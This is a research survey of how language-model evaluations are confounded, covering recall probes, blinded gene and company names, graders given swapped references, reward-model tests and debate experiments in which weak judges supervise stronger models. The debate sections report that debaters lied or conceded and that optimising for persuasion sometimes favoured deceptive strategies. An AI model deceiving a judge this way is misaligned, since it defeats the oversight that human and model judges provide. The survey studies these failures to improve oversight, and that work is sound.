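A name can help an agent in two ways. The agent may know enough biology to predict that a drug will succeed, or it may remember that the drug did succeed. To test for memory, Brilli and Georgila removed the dossier and the prediction task and asked the agent what phase the programme had reached according to the records, allowing "unknown" as an answer.

It gave a definite answer for 238 of the 286 pairs and was right on 83.6% of them. When predicting the outcome of the same 238 without a dossier, it was right on 84.9%. The two sets of answers agreed in 93.7% of cases, compared with about 73% if their errors had been independent:

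0.836 × 0.849 + 0.164 × 0.151 ≈ 0.73

This could mean that the agent was remembering outcomes when it seemed to predict them. But an agent that doesn't remember a phase could also predict one and report it as a memory. Brilli and Georgila therefore asked how many programmes the database listed for each pair, which is hard to work out from biology. Among the 218 numerical answers, the stated number tended to rise with the true one (a rank correlation of 0.65). The relation also held among genes of similar prominence, which wouldn't be expected if the agent were only guessing that famous genes have more programmes.

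The agent reported recognising 73.4% of the benchmark pairs, but only 6.3% of 32 pairs that were absent from the records. Recognising a pair was not associated with the agent's prediction for that pair without the dossier. The probe shows that the agent had access to information about recorded outcomes, but not that it used this information for any particular prediction.

A recall probe is more convincing when knowledge of the subject can't produce the answer. In *Molecular Déjà Vu* (2026), Busch, Tacke and colleagues asked 22 models for published properties of molecules. A good chemist can estimate how well a substance dissolves, but usually not the third significant figure of someone's measurement. The researchers took the answers that matched the first two figures of the published value and counted how many also matched the third. If the digits were evenly spread, guessing would match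 the third about 9.5% of the time. They also counted how many of the answers that matched the first figure matched the second, and flagged a model on a dataset if either rate was significantly higher than knowing only the distribution of the published values would allow.

The researchers flagged 89 of the 264 combinations of model and dataset for signs of recall. On one dataset, a model's median error was 0.02 kcal/mol, although most of the measurements had an assumed uncertainty of 0.6 kcal/mol. The researchers also included 45 textbook boiling points as a positive control, and every model showed recall on those.

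### Why deletion was not enough

Removing the dossier raised accuracy by 5.2 points. The shorter prompt, its different format or the lack of any data to consult could have changed the answers, so Brilli and Georgila decline to conclude that the agent had used the genetic data and been misled by them.

Placebo evidence, like the shuffled evidence in fact-checking, is meant to separate these explanations. Giving the agent another item's dossier, or one with scrambled numbers, also lowered accuracy compared with giving it no dossier. This suggests that the mere presence of a dossier did some harm. But the original dossiers had so little useful content that replacing it could not have lowered accuracy much, even if the agent had read every number carefully.

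A placebo is informative only if it replaces evidence that is known to matter, such as the original passages in fact-checking. If a dossier's content can add only 2 points to an agent's accuracy, replacing it with a placebo lowers accuracy by at most 2 points. That is less than the margin of error on the comparison with no dossier, which was about 3 points with 286 items. If the content can add 40 points, an agent that uses it will lose far more than the margin of error, while one that ignores it will lose almost nothing.

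The positive control added one line that named the right outcome 95% of the time. Accuracy rose to 96.2%, and the agent followed the line on 99.0% of items. When the line was unrelated to the outcome, the agent still followed it on every item and scored 47.9%. The experiment could therefore detect when evidence affected an answer, but following a line that states the answer is much easier than weighing a dozen weak clues. A closer control would use a dossier of the usual length and format in which several numbers together determine the answer.

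Deletion has another weakness in multiple-choice tests, because a model can still use the remaining evidence to rule out the other options. Zhang and Li deleted a gene called PECAM1 from a dataset and asked an agent which gene identifies the cells that line blood vessels. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing but still chose it because it was "the only option left".

### Published tasks

Brilli and Georgila also hid the names in four published tasks. Two come from LAB-Bench, a collection of biology questions since succeeded by *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026). One covers DNA or protein sequences, and the other requires entries from biological databases. The remaining two tasks come from the evaluation suite of the research agent introduced in *Biomni* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

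| Task | Items | What the prompt supplies | Named | Blinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence questions | 21 | The sequences | 95.2% | 100% |
| Database questions | 35 | The name to look up | 62.9% | 17.1% |
| Genes for a screening experiment | 50 | A description of the research | 66.0% | 12.0% |
| Causal gene for a trait | 147 | A trait and a list of genes | 74.2% | 8.2% |

The sequence questions still contain everything needed to answer them when the names are hidden. Hiding the names changed only one of the 21 answers, although 21 items are too few to rule out a small effect. On the causal-gene task, accuracy fell below the 9.3% expected from guessing, and a smaller Claude model had a similar drop of 62.6 points.

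This drop was almost inevitable. Geneticists often find that a stretch of DNA is associated with a trait but don't know which gene in it is responsible. In *Large language models identify causal genes in complex trait GWAS*, Shringarpure, Wang and colleagues show an example prompt that gives the trait "Morning person" and a list of genes. Replacing these names with codes would leave an agent nothing to reason from, because the names are its only link to any evidence. Such a task therefore measures what an agent knows or can look up about genes.

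That knowledge can go beyond memorized answers. Shringarpure and colleagues tested models on unpublished data from 23andMe, a genetic testing company. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's F-score was 0.48 on stretches of DNA that were new to the main public catalogue and 0.42 on known ones. Other research may already have connected some of the genes to the traits, but the model can't have copied its answers for the new stretches from the catalogue. It was also biased toward well-known genes. For levels of a blood protein called C4, it always chose the gene C4A and was always wrong.

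### Removing the passage gradually

The most informative test uses 96 questions from LitQA2, another part of LAB-Bench. Each asks about a finding in a particular research paper and comes with the passage that contains the answer. Brilli and Georgila blacked out a growing share of the passage, but never the names in it. They did this at the same positions in the named and blinded versions, so the two differed only in the names:

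| Words removed | Named | Blinded | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 0 |
| 33% | 95.8% | 94.8% | 1.0 |
| 66% | 86.5% | 77.1% | 9.4 |
| 100% | 53.1% | 39.6% | 13.5 |

With the full passage, the agent answered 95 of the 96 questions correctly whether the names were shown or hidden. With every other word removed, it answered 51 correctly with the names shown and 38 with them hidden. The widening of the gap as words were removed is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.004), but the result comes from a single scheme for choosing which words to remove. The 95% confidence interval for the final 13.5-point gap is also wide, from 2.9 to 24.2 points.

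These results suggest that agents rely on names mainly when the evidence is incomplete. They also explain why a benchmark can seem sound when the prompt contains a decisive passage but fail when it doesn't. *Epistemic Blinding* (Cuccarese, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Claude's rankings of possible cancer drug targets. The top-20 lists with and without gene names shared 90% of their genes for a leukaemia with clear genetic signals and 75% for a brain cancer with weak ones. This is weaker support, because it covers only four cancers and some variation is likely between any two runs.

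### Whether the codes themselves do harm

Hiding a name removes useful meaning as well as a cue that might trigger memory. An agent that no longer knows which disease a number refers to may reason worse, so the 25.2-point gap on the clinical task is an upper limit on the effect of recognising the names. Brilli and Georgila tested only two models, both from the Claude family, and other models may perform differently with codes.

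In the tests with full LitQA2 passages, the codes did no measurable harm when the answer was in the text. Zhang and Li's evidence is stronger because their questions require data analysis. In ten tasks, they replaced gene names with codes, using the same codes in the data and the questions. This reduced the Claude agents' accuracy without any data from 87% to 27%, close to chance, but hardly changed their accuracy with the data.

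Zhang and Li then edited the data so that a different answer became right, checking each edit with a statistic they had chosen in advance. The agents followed the edited data in 58% of runs with the real names and in 93% with the codes. The agents could therefore analyse the data, and their knowledge of the genes had probably kept them from accepting the result. A biologist might also distrust data that contradict established knowledge, but most of the runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict.

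In other subjects, blinding can remove the evidence a model needs. Busch and colleagues hid molecules by replacing the characters in their written structures. This reduced recall and raised the models' errors, but it also took away the chemical information the models needed to predict without recall.

### Checking that the disguise works

Brilli and Georgila also tried replacing gene names with descriptions of what the genes do, which keeps more of the meaning. Asked to identify the genes, a model named the exact gene for 114 of 120 descriptions, compared with 2 of 72 prompts with codes. Because descriptions can reveal the genes, designers should always check whether a model can recover the hidden names.

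Numbers and old file names can also reveal what a test is meant to hide. According to Cuccarese, a 42% mutation rate in colorectal cancer is enough to identify the gene KRAS. During development, one of Zhang and Li's agents identified an edit from an old file name left inside a compressed file.

*Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (Koyun, 2026) measured how much the rest of a trial's description leaks about the treatment, in a test where the treatment's name is part of the evidence. Models predicted how much better or worse patients did on a treatment than on the alternative, with and without information about the treatment. Without it, a model could still name the drug's class 45% of the time, compared with 2% by chance, because the disease and entry criteria narrow down the possibilities. Telling Claude Sonnet 5 what the drug was reduced its squared error by 20%, which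 understates the value of knowing the drug because the model could already guess some of that information.

### Company names in financial news

Researchers who test language models on old financial news hide company names because the model's training data may include what happened next. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, replaced company names with "Blahblahblah" and used GPT-3.5 to classify whether each headline was good news. For headlines from the period covered by its training data, trading on these classifications was more profitable with the names hidden. What the model had learned about the companies apparently distorted its classifications, and this reduced profits more than any memorized later prices raised them.

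Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, found that hiding names made predictions of credit downgrades worse, even for company calls held after the model's training data ended. The model couldn't have remembered those outcomes, so hiding the names must have removed useful information. For example, ten thousand layoffs mean something different at a failing retailer than at a profitable technology company. Simple masking left 67% of the companies identifiable, while repeated masking and rewriting by a language model reduced this to 9%.

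When hiding names lowers a model's score, comparing its results on events from before and after the end of its training can help show whether it could no longer recall what it had memorized or had lost useful information. Brilli and Georgila could not make this comparison for their drug programmes because all the outcomes come from a single 2023 snapshot without dates for individual outcomes.

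## Graders given a swapped reference answer

When models answer in full sentences, a program that looks for an exact match misses many right answers, so researchers often use a language model as the grader. The grader receives the question, the answer to be graded and a reference answer, which is the evidence here, and decides whether the answer agrees with the reference.

Graders generally do better with evidence than without it. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had three models check claims with and without the source text. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on faulty and sound items, was 56.5–58.7% without the source and 77.5–79.5% with it, where chance is 50%. But these results don't show what a grader does when its evidence contradicts what it learned in training.

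### Two references and two answers

Lee and colleagues created such contradictions by swapping the reference. They used questions from four datasets and had a model write one sentence that gives the original answer and one that gives the swapped answer. The grader then saw each sentence with each reference. For example, one question asks who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and the swapped reference is the actor Bing Russell:

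| | Answer: Shere Khan | Answer: Bing Russell |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference: Shere Khan** | correct | incorrect |
| **Reference: Bing Russell** | incorrect | correct |

Each answer is correct with one reference and incorrect with the other, so a grader that ignores the reference gets half of the verdicts right on average. Lee and colleagues measure the effect of the swap as

gap = accuracy with original references − accuracy with swapped references

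The same gap can come from opposite mistakes. Suppose a grader remembers that the enemy is Shere Khan and accepts an answer according to one of these rules:

| The grader accepts an answer if it matches | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference |
|---|---|---|
| the reference | 100% | 100% |
| its memory | 100% | 0% |
| both | 100% | 50% (rejects both answers) |
| either | 100% | 50% (accepts both answers) |

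With ordinary references, all four rules give perfect scores.

### Results for thirteen graders

These are the results on SciQ, a set of science questions, with random swaps, which replace the reference with another answer of the same type from the dataset. The last two columns show what the graders did when the reference was swapped, and a perfect grader would score 100% in both:

| Grader | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, swapped | Rejects the original answer | Accepts the swapped answer |
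|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 91.8% | 98.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 74.6% | 94.4% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning | 98.3% | 58.3% | 24.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.5% | 57.2% | 96.2% | 18.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 81.2% | 32.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.6% | 56.5% | 87.5% | 25.6% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1% | 54.7% | 91.2% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 85.5% | 14.0% |
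| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 83.9% | 14.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 95.0% | 45.7% | 68.1% | 23.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.2% | 44.2% | 48.0% | 40.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 42.1% | 30.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 23.1% | 47.1% |

GPT-4o scored 49.8% because it rejected both answers most of the time, not because it guessed. It did use the reference, since it accepted the original answer at least 96% of the time with the original reference and only 14.5% of the time with the swapped one. But it also usually rejected the swapped answer, as a grader would if it required an answer to match both the reference and its memory.

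The small Qwen-3 model with reasoning made the opposite mistake by accepting 76% of the original answers, which no longer matched the swapped reference. It also accepted almost every answer that did match. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B scored well below 50%, so they must often have graded from memory instead of the reference.

Larger models were not generally better. In Qwen-2.5, the gap grew from 42.3 points at 7B to 57.6 at 72B, perhaps because larger models remember more. But in Qwen-3 with reasoning, it shrank from 40.0 points at 4B to 13.8 at 30B. Without reasoning, the gap at 30B was much larger, at 49.3 points.

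### Plausible swaps and the grader's own answers

A random swap can produce an absurd reference, such as one giving the University of California 126 campuses. Lee and colleagues therefore also had GPT-5 write plausible wrong answers, and kept only those that none of the thirteen graders considered correct. GPT-4o's gap fell from 48.7 points with random swaps to 22.0 with plausible ones on SciQ, and from 37.3 to 13.0 on questions that people had typed into Google. Much of the gap with random swaps therefore depends on how absurd the reference is, as it does with altered documents.

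The graders' memory also seems to affect the size of the gap. Gaps were larger when the swapped reference was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, and smaller for facts that change quickly. When Lee and colleagues selected questions on which a grader's own answer differed from the original reference, and used that answer as the swapped reference, the gap nearly vanished.

They conclude that graders can apply a swapped reference when it agrees with what they remember. The result supports this, but it doesn't fit the idea that every conflict with memory causes errors. On these questions, the original reference conflicts with the grader's answer, so accuracy should have been lower with the original than with the swapped reference, but it was about equal. The graders may have been unsure of these answers, or some of the answers may have been other wordings of the reference.

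Better instructions helped GPT-4o only a little. Telling it to use only the reference reduced its gap on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points with random swaps and from 22.0 to 20.2 with plausible ones. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the gap to 17.8 points with plausible swaps but increased it to 66.2 with random ones. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which this reasoning turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them GPT-4o relied on its own knowledge instead of the reference. On the Mowgli question, it wrote that "the reference entity is incorrect" and rejected the answer that matched the reference.

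### Is the limitation fundamental?

Lee and colleagues' own results for GPT-5 are strong evidence against their claim that these failures are a fundamental limitation of using language models as graders. Without special instructions, GPT-5's gap was at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets with random swaps, and at most 1.3 with plausible ones. Its remaining errors on SciQ mostly came from accepting the original answer after the reference had changed, which it did 8.2% of the time. Ambiguous items may account for some of these errors, because GPT-5 also accepted 4.8% of the swapped answers when grading them against the original reference.

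In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues tested five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on a related task, marking 1,151 physics answers. False reference solutions made the marks less accurate, so these models tended to defer to the reference, whereas GPT-4o had tended to overrule it. But the false solutions hardly affected how the models ranked the answers. Marking strictly by those solutions should have lowered the best answers' marks and changed the ranking, so the models probably still relied partly on their own knowledge of physics.

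*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) compared graders on texts that models had written from true data or from altered data, such as a wrong date for a battle. The graders scored each text's faithfulness to its data from 1 to 5. On average, Kimi K3 scored the texts from altered data 0.05 points lower than those from true data, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored them 0.18 points lower. Both graded the same texts, so the difference between these gaps must come from the graders. Kimi agreed much better with human scores, but it still slightly favoured true data, scoring texts from true data 0.35 points too high and texts from altered data 0.16 points too high.

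A grader that always follows the reference can also make mistakes, because references are often incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes 26 answers that were factually right but didn't match the reference. Graders given only the references scored these answers 0.29–0.34 on average, compared with 0.65–0.78 for graders given retrieved facts.

### Changing the answer or the rubric

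Many graders apply a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, instead of a reference answer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the rubrics alone, and it predicted the verdicts of a small grader, Qwen2.5-7B, better than chance. This partial-input baseline doesn't show that the grader ignored the answers, because some criteria are harder to meet than others.

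Their paired tests are more direct. When they replaced an answer that met a criterion with one that violated it, the grader correctly changed its verdict in 37.7% of 493 pairs. When they reversed the criterion instead, the grader correctly changed its verdict in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. A small model wrote the reversed answers and criteria, so some may not have been true opposites. The grader is from 2024, and stronger ones would probably do better.

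*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tests the opposite problem, a change that should make no difference. It reverses the numbering of a rating scale's levels but keeps each level's description. After the new scores were converted back to the original scale, their agreement with the earlier scores did not improve for any of 35 combinations of grader and benchmark, and often fell.

### Evidence that the judge lists but doesn't follow

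A wrong verdict doesn't show whether a judge missed the evidence or noticed it and decided against it. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) separated these possibilities in fact-checking. Xu gave four judges 150 claims that annotators of the AVeriTeC dataset had marked as having evidence on both sides, along with the annotators' evidence. The judges could answer "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" or "not enough information". Between 21% and 48% of their verdicts were one-sided.

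Xu also had each judge list the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict with this list in front of it:

| Judge | One-sided verdicts | One-sided verdicts after listing | Of these, the judge had listed opposing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 18.0% | 18 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 22.1% | 23 of 33 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 38.9% | 27 of 58 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 25.0% | 13 of 37 |

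Listing the evidence helped three of the four judges. For GPT-5.6 Terra, it removed 17 one-sided verdicts, but the model also labelled 11 more claims as conflicting when the evidence pointed only one way.

In a separate conversation, Xu asked the judges only to say whether the evidence contained material support and material refutation, and to quote both. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of the 44 claims on which it had originally given a one-sided verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. When a one-sided verdict was right, they reported a conflict in only 7.5% and 11.6% of claims, respectively. Xu considered this check unreliable for the other two judges, because they often missed conflicts that they had reported in their verdicts.

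A designer therefore needs one test of whether the judge can find the opposing evidence and another of whether that evidence affects its verdict. The first asks the judge to list the evidence, and the second deletes the evidence to see whether the verdict changes. The two failures also need different fixes, because a better way to find evidence may help a judge that misses it but won't help one that has already found it and overrules it.

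Xu's exact rates are less certain than his finding that judges list evidence on both sides and then give a one-sided verdict. One claim is that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but mentions a possible risk from long use of N95 masks by people with lung disease. A careful reader could list both points and still reasonably answer "refutes". Two people reviewed 20 of the claims, and there was no claim that both labelled "conflicting". Xu had also switched off or minimised the models' reasoning, a setting that made a large difference in the swapped-reference tests. But his instructions strongly encouraged the "conflicting" verdict, and with neutral instructions the judges gave one-sided verdicts on 59–64% of the claims.

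Irrelevant information can also override evidence available to a judge. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that a single cue from an earlier screening caused every judge to reverse some of its correct verdicts, even though the judges could investigate the evidence themselves.

### Reward models with only the prompt changed

A reward model scores another model's responses during training, so that the other model learns to produce high-scoring ones. The right score depends on what the user asked for, so the prompt serves as evidence. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models use this evidence. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses in different styles and four prompts, each best answered by a different response. For instance, a short formal definition of armed robbery suits a request for precise legal wording, while a long casual one suits a workshop for teenagers.

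A reward model succeeds on a prompt only if it scores the right response higher than the other three. A model that ignores the prompt gives the same four scores every time, so its top-scored response is right for one prompt in four (25%). If two responses tie for the top score, such a model never succeeds. When only two responses are compared, each is right for one of the two prompts, so a model that ignores the prompt succeeds 50% of the time.

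Each prompt also has two paraphrases, and consistency is the share of cases in which the model ranks the responses identically for all three wordings:

| Reward model | Best of four | Pairs | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the prompt, no ties | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranks all four together | 49.3% | 69.8% | 16.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 49.2% | 70.0% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, as a verifier | 43.8% | 66.8% | 34.6% |
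| DeepSeek-V3.2, scores each separately | 29.2% | 52.5% | 42.3% |

The best of the 24 reward models therefore picked the right response about half of the time. After correcting for the 25% that a model could get without the prompt, this is about a third of the possible improvement:

(49.3 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 32%

Consistency is misleading without the accuracy figures, because a model that ignores the prompt is perfectly consistent. The weakest result, 20.0% for Qwen2.5-7B when it scored each response separately, is below what a model would score by ignoring the prompt, probably because of ties. Language models wrote the prompts and people checked only a fifth of the items, so some prompts may suit more than one response.

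Keeping the prompt fixed and changing only the surface of a response tests the opposite requirement, that the preference should stay the same. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, changed features such as formatting and wordiness in the preferred response of each training pair. They measured how much this changed its lead over the rejected response and whether it reversed the preference. During training, they gave less weight to pairs where the effect was large:

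weight = max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity)

This raised a 4B reward model's accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% on the hard part of RM-Bench, where surface features are poor guides to quality. That is only chance level for a choice between two responses. An 8B model improved from 49.8% to 54.4%. A designer needs both kinds of test, because a reward model that ignores the prompt could get a perfect score on this one.

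## Debate judges who cannot read the source text

When a question is too hard for the people supervising a model, they may have no reference answer to give a grader. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate for such questions in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or another model, decides which is right. Each debater gains by exposing the other's errors, so the judge should hear about flaws it would not have found alone. They hoped that lying is harder than refuting a lie, in which case models trained to win debates would learn to tell the truth.

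To test debate, researchers need questions whose answers they know and the judge doesn't. In many experiments, the debaters read a long story that is hidden from the judge. The judge sees only the question, two possible answers, the debaters' arguments and short quotations from the story. A program marks a quotation as verified if it matches the story word for word. Verified quotations are the only evidence in the debate transcript that a debater cannot make up.

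### Questions that defeat skimming

Most of these experiments use questions from a reading test that Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) introduced in *QuALITY*. Its texts are mostly science fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, a public library of free e-books, and average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Hired writers read each text in full and wrote questions with four options. Two groups of online workers then tried them:

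1. Five workers read the question and options, had 40 seconds to skim or search the text, and then had 5 more seconds to answer.
2. Three or five other workers read the whole text without a time limit, answered the question and said whether it was clear.

A question stayed in the dataset if most readers considered it clear and a majority agreed on the answer. It entered the hard subset if most skimmers got it wrong, which happened for 3,360 of 6,737 questions. With only five skimmers, this screen is rough. A question that each skimmer has a 50% chance of answering correctly enters the hard subset half the time.

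Debate experiments usually keep two of the four answer options, the right one and the wrong one that readers found most tempting. Some also drop questions that need only a sentence or two of context, because a single quotation could settle them.

Answering without the text is a different shortcut from skimming it. When Pang and colleagues trained a model on the questions and options alone, it got 43.3% right overall and 38.2% on the hard subset, compared with 25% by chance. The options therefore contain clues to the answer even on the hard questions. A judge trained on *QuALITY* could learn to use these clues, so researchers should measure its accuracy without the text after training.

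### The main experiments

The first experiments found no benefit from debate. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, tested human judges who hadn't read the full text. People who knew the text wrote one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, and reading both did not help the judges. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the same group added a round of counter-arguments, and judges still did about as well without any arguments as with them.

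Longer, interactive debates worked better. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people, most of them from a university debating team, to act as both debaters and judges. In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation, and the judge could ask questions. For comparison, a single adviser argued for the right answer half of the time and for the wrong one otherwise. Judges were right in 84% of human debates and 74% of sessions with a human adviser. When GPT-4 acted as the debaters or the adviser, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of adviser sessions, so debate had no clear advantage.

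In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo as the debaters. They produced 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that a model rated most persuasive. They also measured a floor, the judge's accuracy with only the question and the two answers, and for model judges a ceiling, the accuracy with the whole story:

| Judge | No text | Single adviser | Debate | Whole text |
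|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 75.6% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | not measured |

Debate closed more than half of the gap between the model's floor and its ceiling:

(75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48) = 62%

Khan and colleagues took their human ceiling of 89% from the original *QuALITY* study. They expected the true ceiling to be higher because they had kept only the clearest questions. The human floor of 60% is above chance, so the questions or options may have helped a little.

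Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks, with four models as judges and Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters. On the three tasks where the article was hidden from the judge, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better with debate than when answering alone without the article. Every judge did better when it could read the article than it did with debate. One of these tasks was BoolQ, which models can often answer from memory, so the score without the article is a less useful baseline there.

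Debate's advantage mostly disappeared when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. On these tasks, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly, made no significant difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro, and lowered the accuracy of Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging debates between copies of itself.

### What helped the judge

A score above the no-text floor shows that the transcript helped, because it is the only information the judge gained. But the transcript contains quotations, arguments and signs of each debater's behavior, and any of these could have raised the score.

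Khan and colleagues found that a GPT-4 Turbo judge was most accurate when the debaters could only quote, less accurate when they could quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. The order was the same when a single adviser replaced the debaters. Much of the judge's accuracy therefore came from the quotations, and adding arguments reduced it because free text helped the side defending the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues still included arguments in their main experiments because they thought this made the debates more natural for people to read.

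This ablation is the most direct evidence that the judges relied on text from the story, but it removes quotations without altering them. A judge could do well just by picking the side with more or longer quotations, if the honest side usually finds better material. Replacing each quotation with a verified one of the same length from elsewhere in the story would test this. Khan and colleagues also found that judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite instructions not to trust them, so the verification label alone doesn't ensure that a judge uses the evidence properly.

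Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, separated other parts of debate. They trained a small Llama model to argue and a version of GPT-4 Turbo to judge, and compared four arrangements:

| What the judge receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One adviser, right half of the time | 68% |
| An adviser for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
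| An adviser for each answer, side by side | 75% |
| A debate, in which each side can reply to the other | 77% |

Most of the gain over a single adviser came from hearing and comparing a case for each answer. The chance to reply added at most two points, and one-round debates, which allow no reply, gave about the same accuracy as two-round ones. Refutation, the original motivation for debate, seems to have contributed little here. Training the model to win debates nearly doubled the number of words it quoted and raised the judge's accuracy by four points, which again suggests that quotations matter.

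A debater's behaviour can also reveal the answer. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, people judging a GPT-4 adviser were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer but only 74% when it argued for the right one. Its clumsy lies apparently helped judges more than its honest arguments did. Khan and colleagues noticed that their debaters often conceded when assigned the wrong answer. A judge can use such signs without understanding the story, and the signs may disappear as models become better at defending false claims.

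Quoting more of the story to judges doesn't guarantee better verdicts. In Michael and colleagues' study, human advisers revealed 5.8% of the story on average, compared with 3.5% in human debates, yet judges did worse with advisers. In 52% of the errors with an adviser, the judge had failed to get key evidence from someone defending the wrong answer. In a debate, the opponent could supply that evidence, although in 46% of debate errors the honest debater had left out something important.

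### Stories that the judge may remember

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, state that hiding the story prevents the judge from relying on background knowledge. This is a reasonable assumption for human judges. Michael and colleagues asked theirs for a probability before each debate, and in 91% of debates it was between 45% and 55%. But they warn that the stories are probably in GPT-4's training data, which makes the assumption doubtful for a model.

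The 48% floor measured by Khan and colleagues is some evidence that the judge had not memorised the answers, because a model that had should have scored above 50%. However, a short question, such as why a family is travelling, may not be enough for a model to recall a particular story. A debate adds names, events and exact sentences, which could be enough. A fairer test of the floor would give the judge the question and a few verified quotations that identify the story without bearing on the answer. If accuracy then rose above 50%, memory would be the likely reason.

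In their main experiment, Reedi and colleagues repeatedly selected and rewrote debating instructions that persuaded a model judge. In one run with a small model, strategies based on rational argument led until the last 2 of 20 rounds of selection, when strategies based on deception overtook them. In another run, more persuasive strategies tended to produce more accurate verdicts, but that run used only ten questions. A high win rate therefore can't replace a check on why the judge was persuaded.

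### Judges who can check the problem themselves

If hidden-text debate works mainly by passing on evidence, it should help less when the judge already has that evidence. A debater might still help by pointing out something the judge overlooked.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (May 2026) tested whether debate helps a weak judge decide if a stronger model's solution is right in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. The strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a second copy of the model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it. The judge saw the problem, the solution and the discussion. For comparison, the same judge also assessed solutions with only the proposer's solution and defence.

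The score is the F1 measure, averaged over right and wrong solutions. Elasky and colleagues also reviewed transcripts that ended in a correct verdict to see how often the judge had checked the solution for itself:

| Judge | Gain in score from the critic (points) | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
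| Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gain for Qwen3.5-35B fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The last two judges, which didn't benefit, often stopped checking once a critic had spoken, and summarised the critic's opinion as if it were testimony. Their critics were also no better than the judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so these judges might not have gained much even if they had checked. The experiment can't separate these causes, because both were present in the same two pairings.

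Critics also approved wrong solutions more often than they invented faults in right ones. In most of the visual puzzle errors that the researchers reviewed, the critic had adopted the proposer's view of the puzzle instead of working from the examples. A designer can check for this by giving the judge the same problem with two different proposed solutions and recording whether it tests each one against the examples. The critic's first message accounted for the whole gain. Later replies added almost nothing, as with Arnesen and colleagues' debaters.

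*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, August 2026) examined panels whose members all receive the same evidence. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat, told to act as a sceptic, an advocate and a subject expert, judged whether a passage supported a claim. They answered separately, read one another's arguments and answered again. A fixed rule then combined their verdicts.

The panel's accuracy ranged from 8.5 points above that of a single GPT-5 mini on VitaminC, the fact-checking dataset made from Wikipedia edits, to 4.4 points below it on SciFact. The panel used a different model, so these differences don't isolate the effect of discussion. When Ji replaced the single judge with a reasoning model, the panel scored 1.3 points below that judge on VitaminC.

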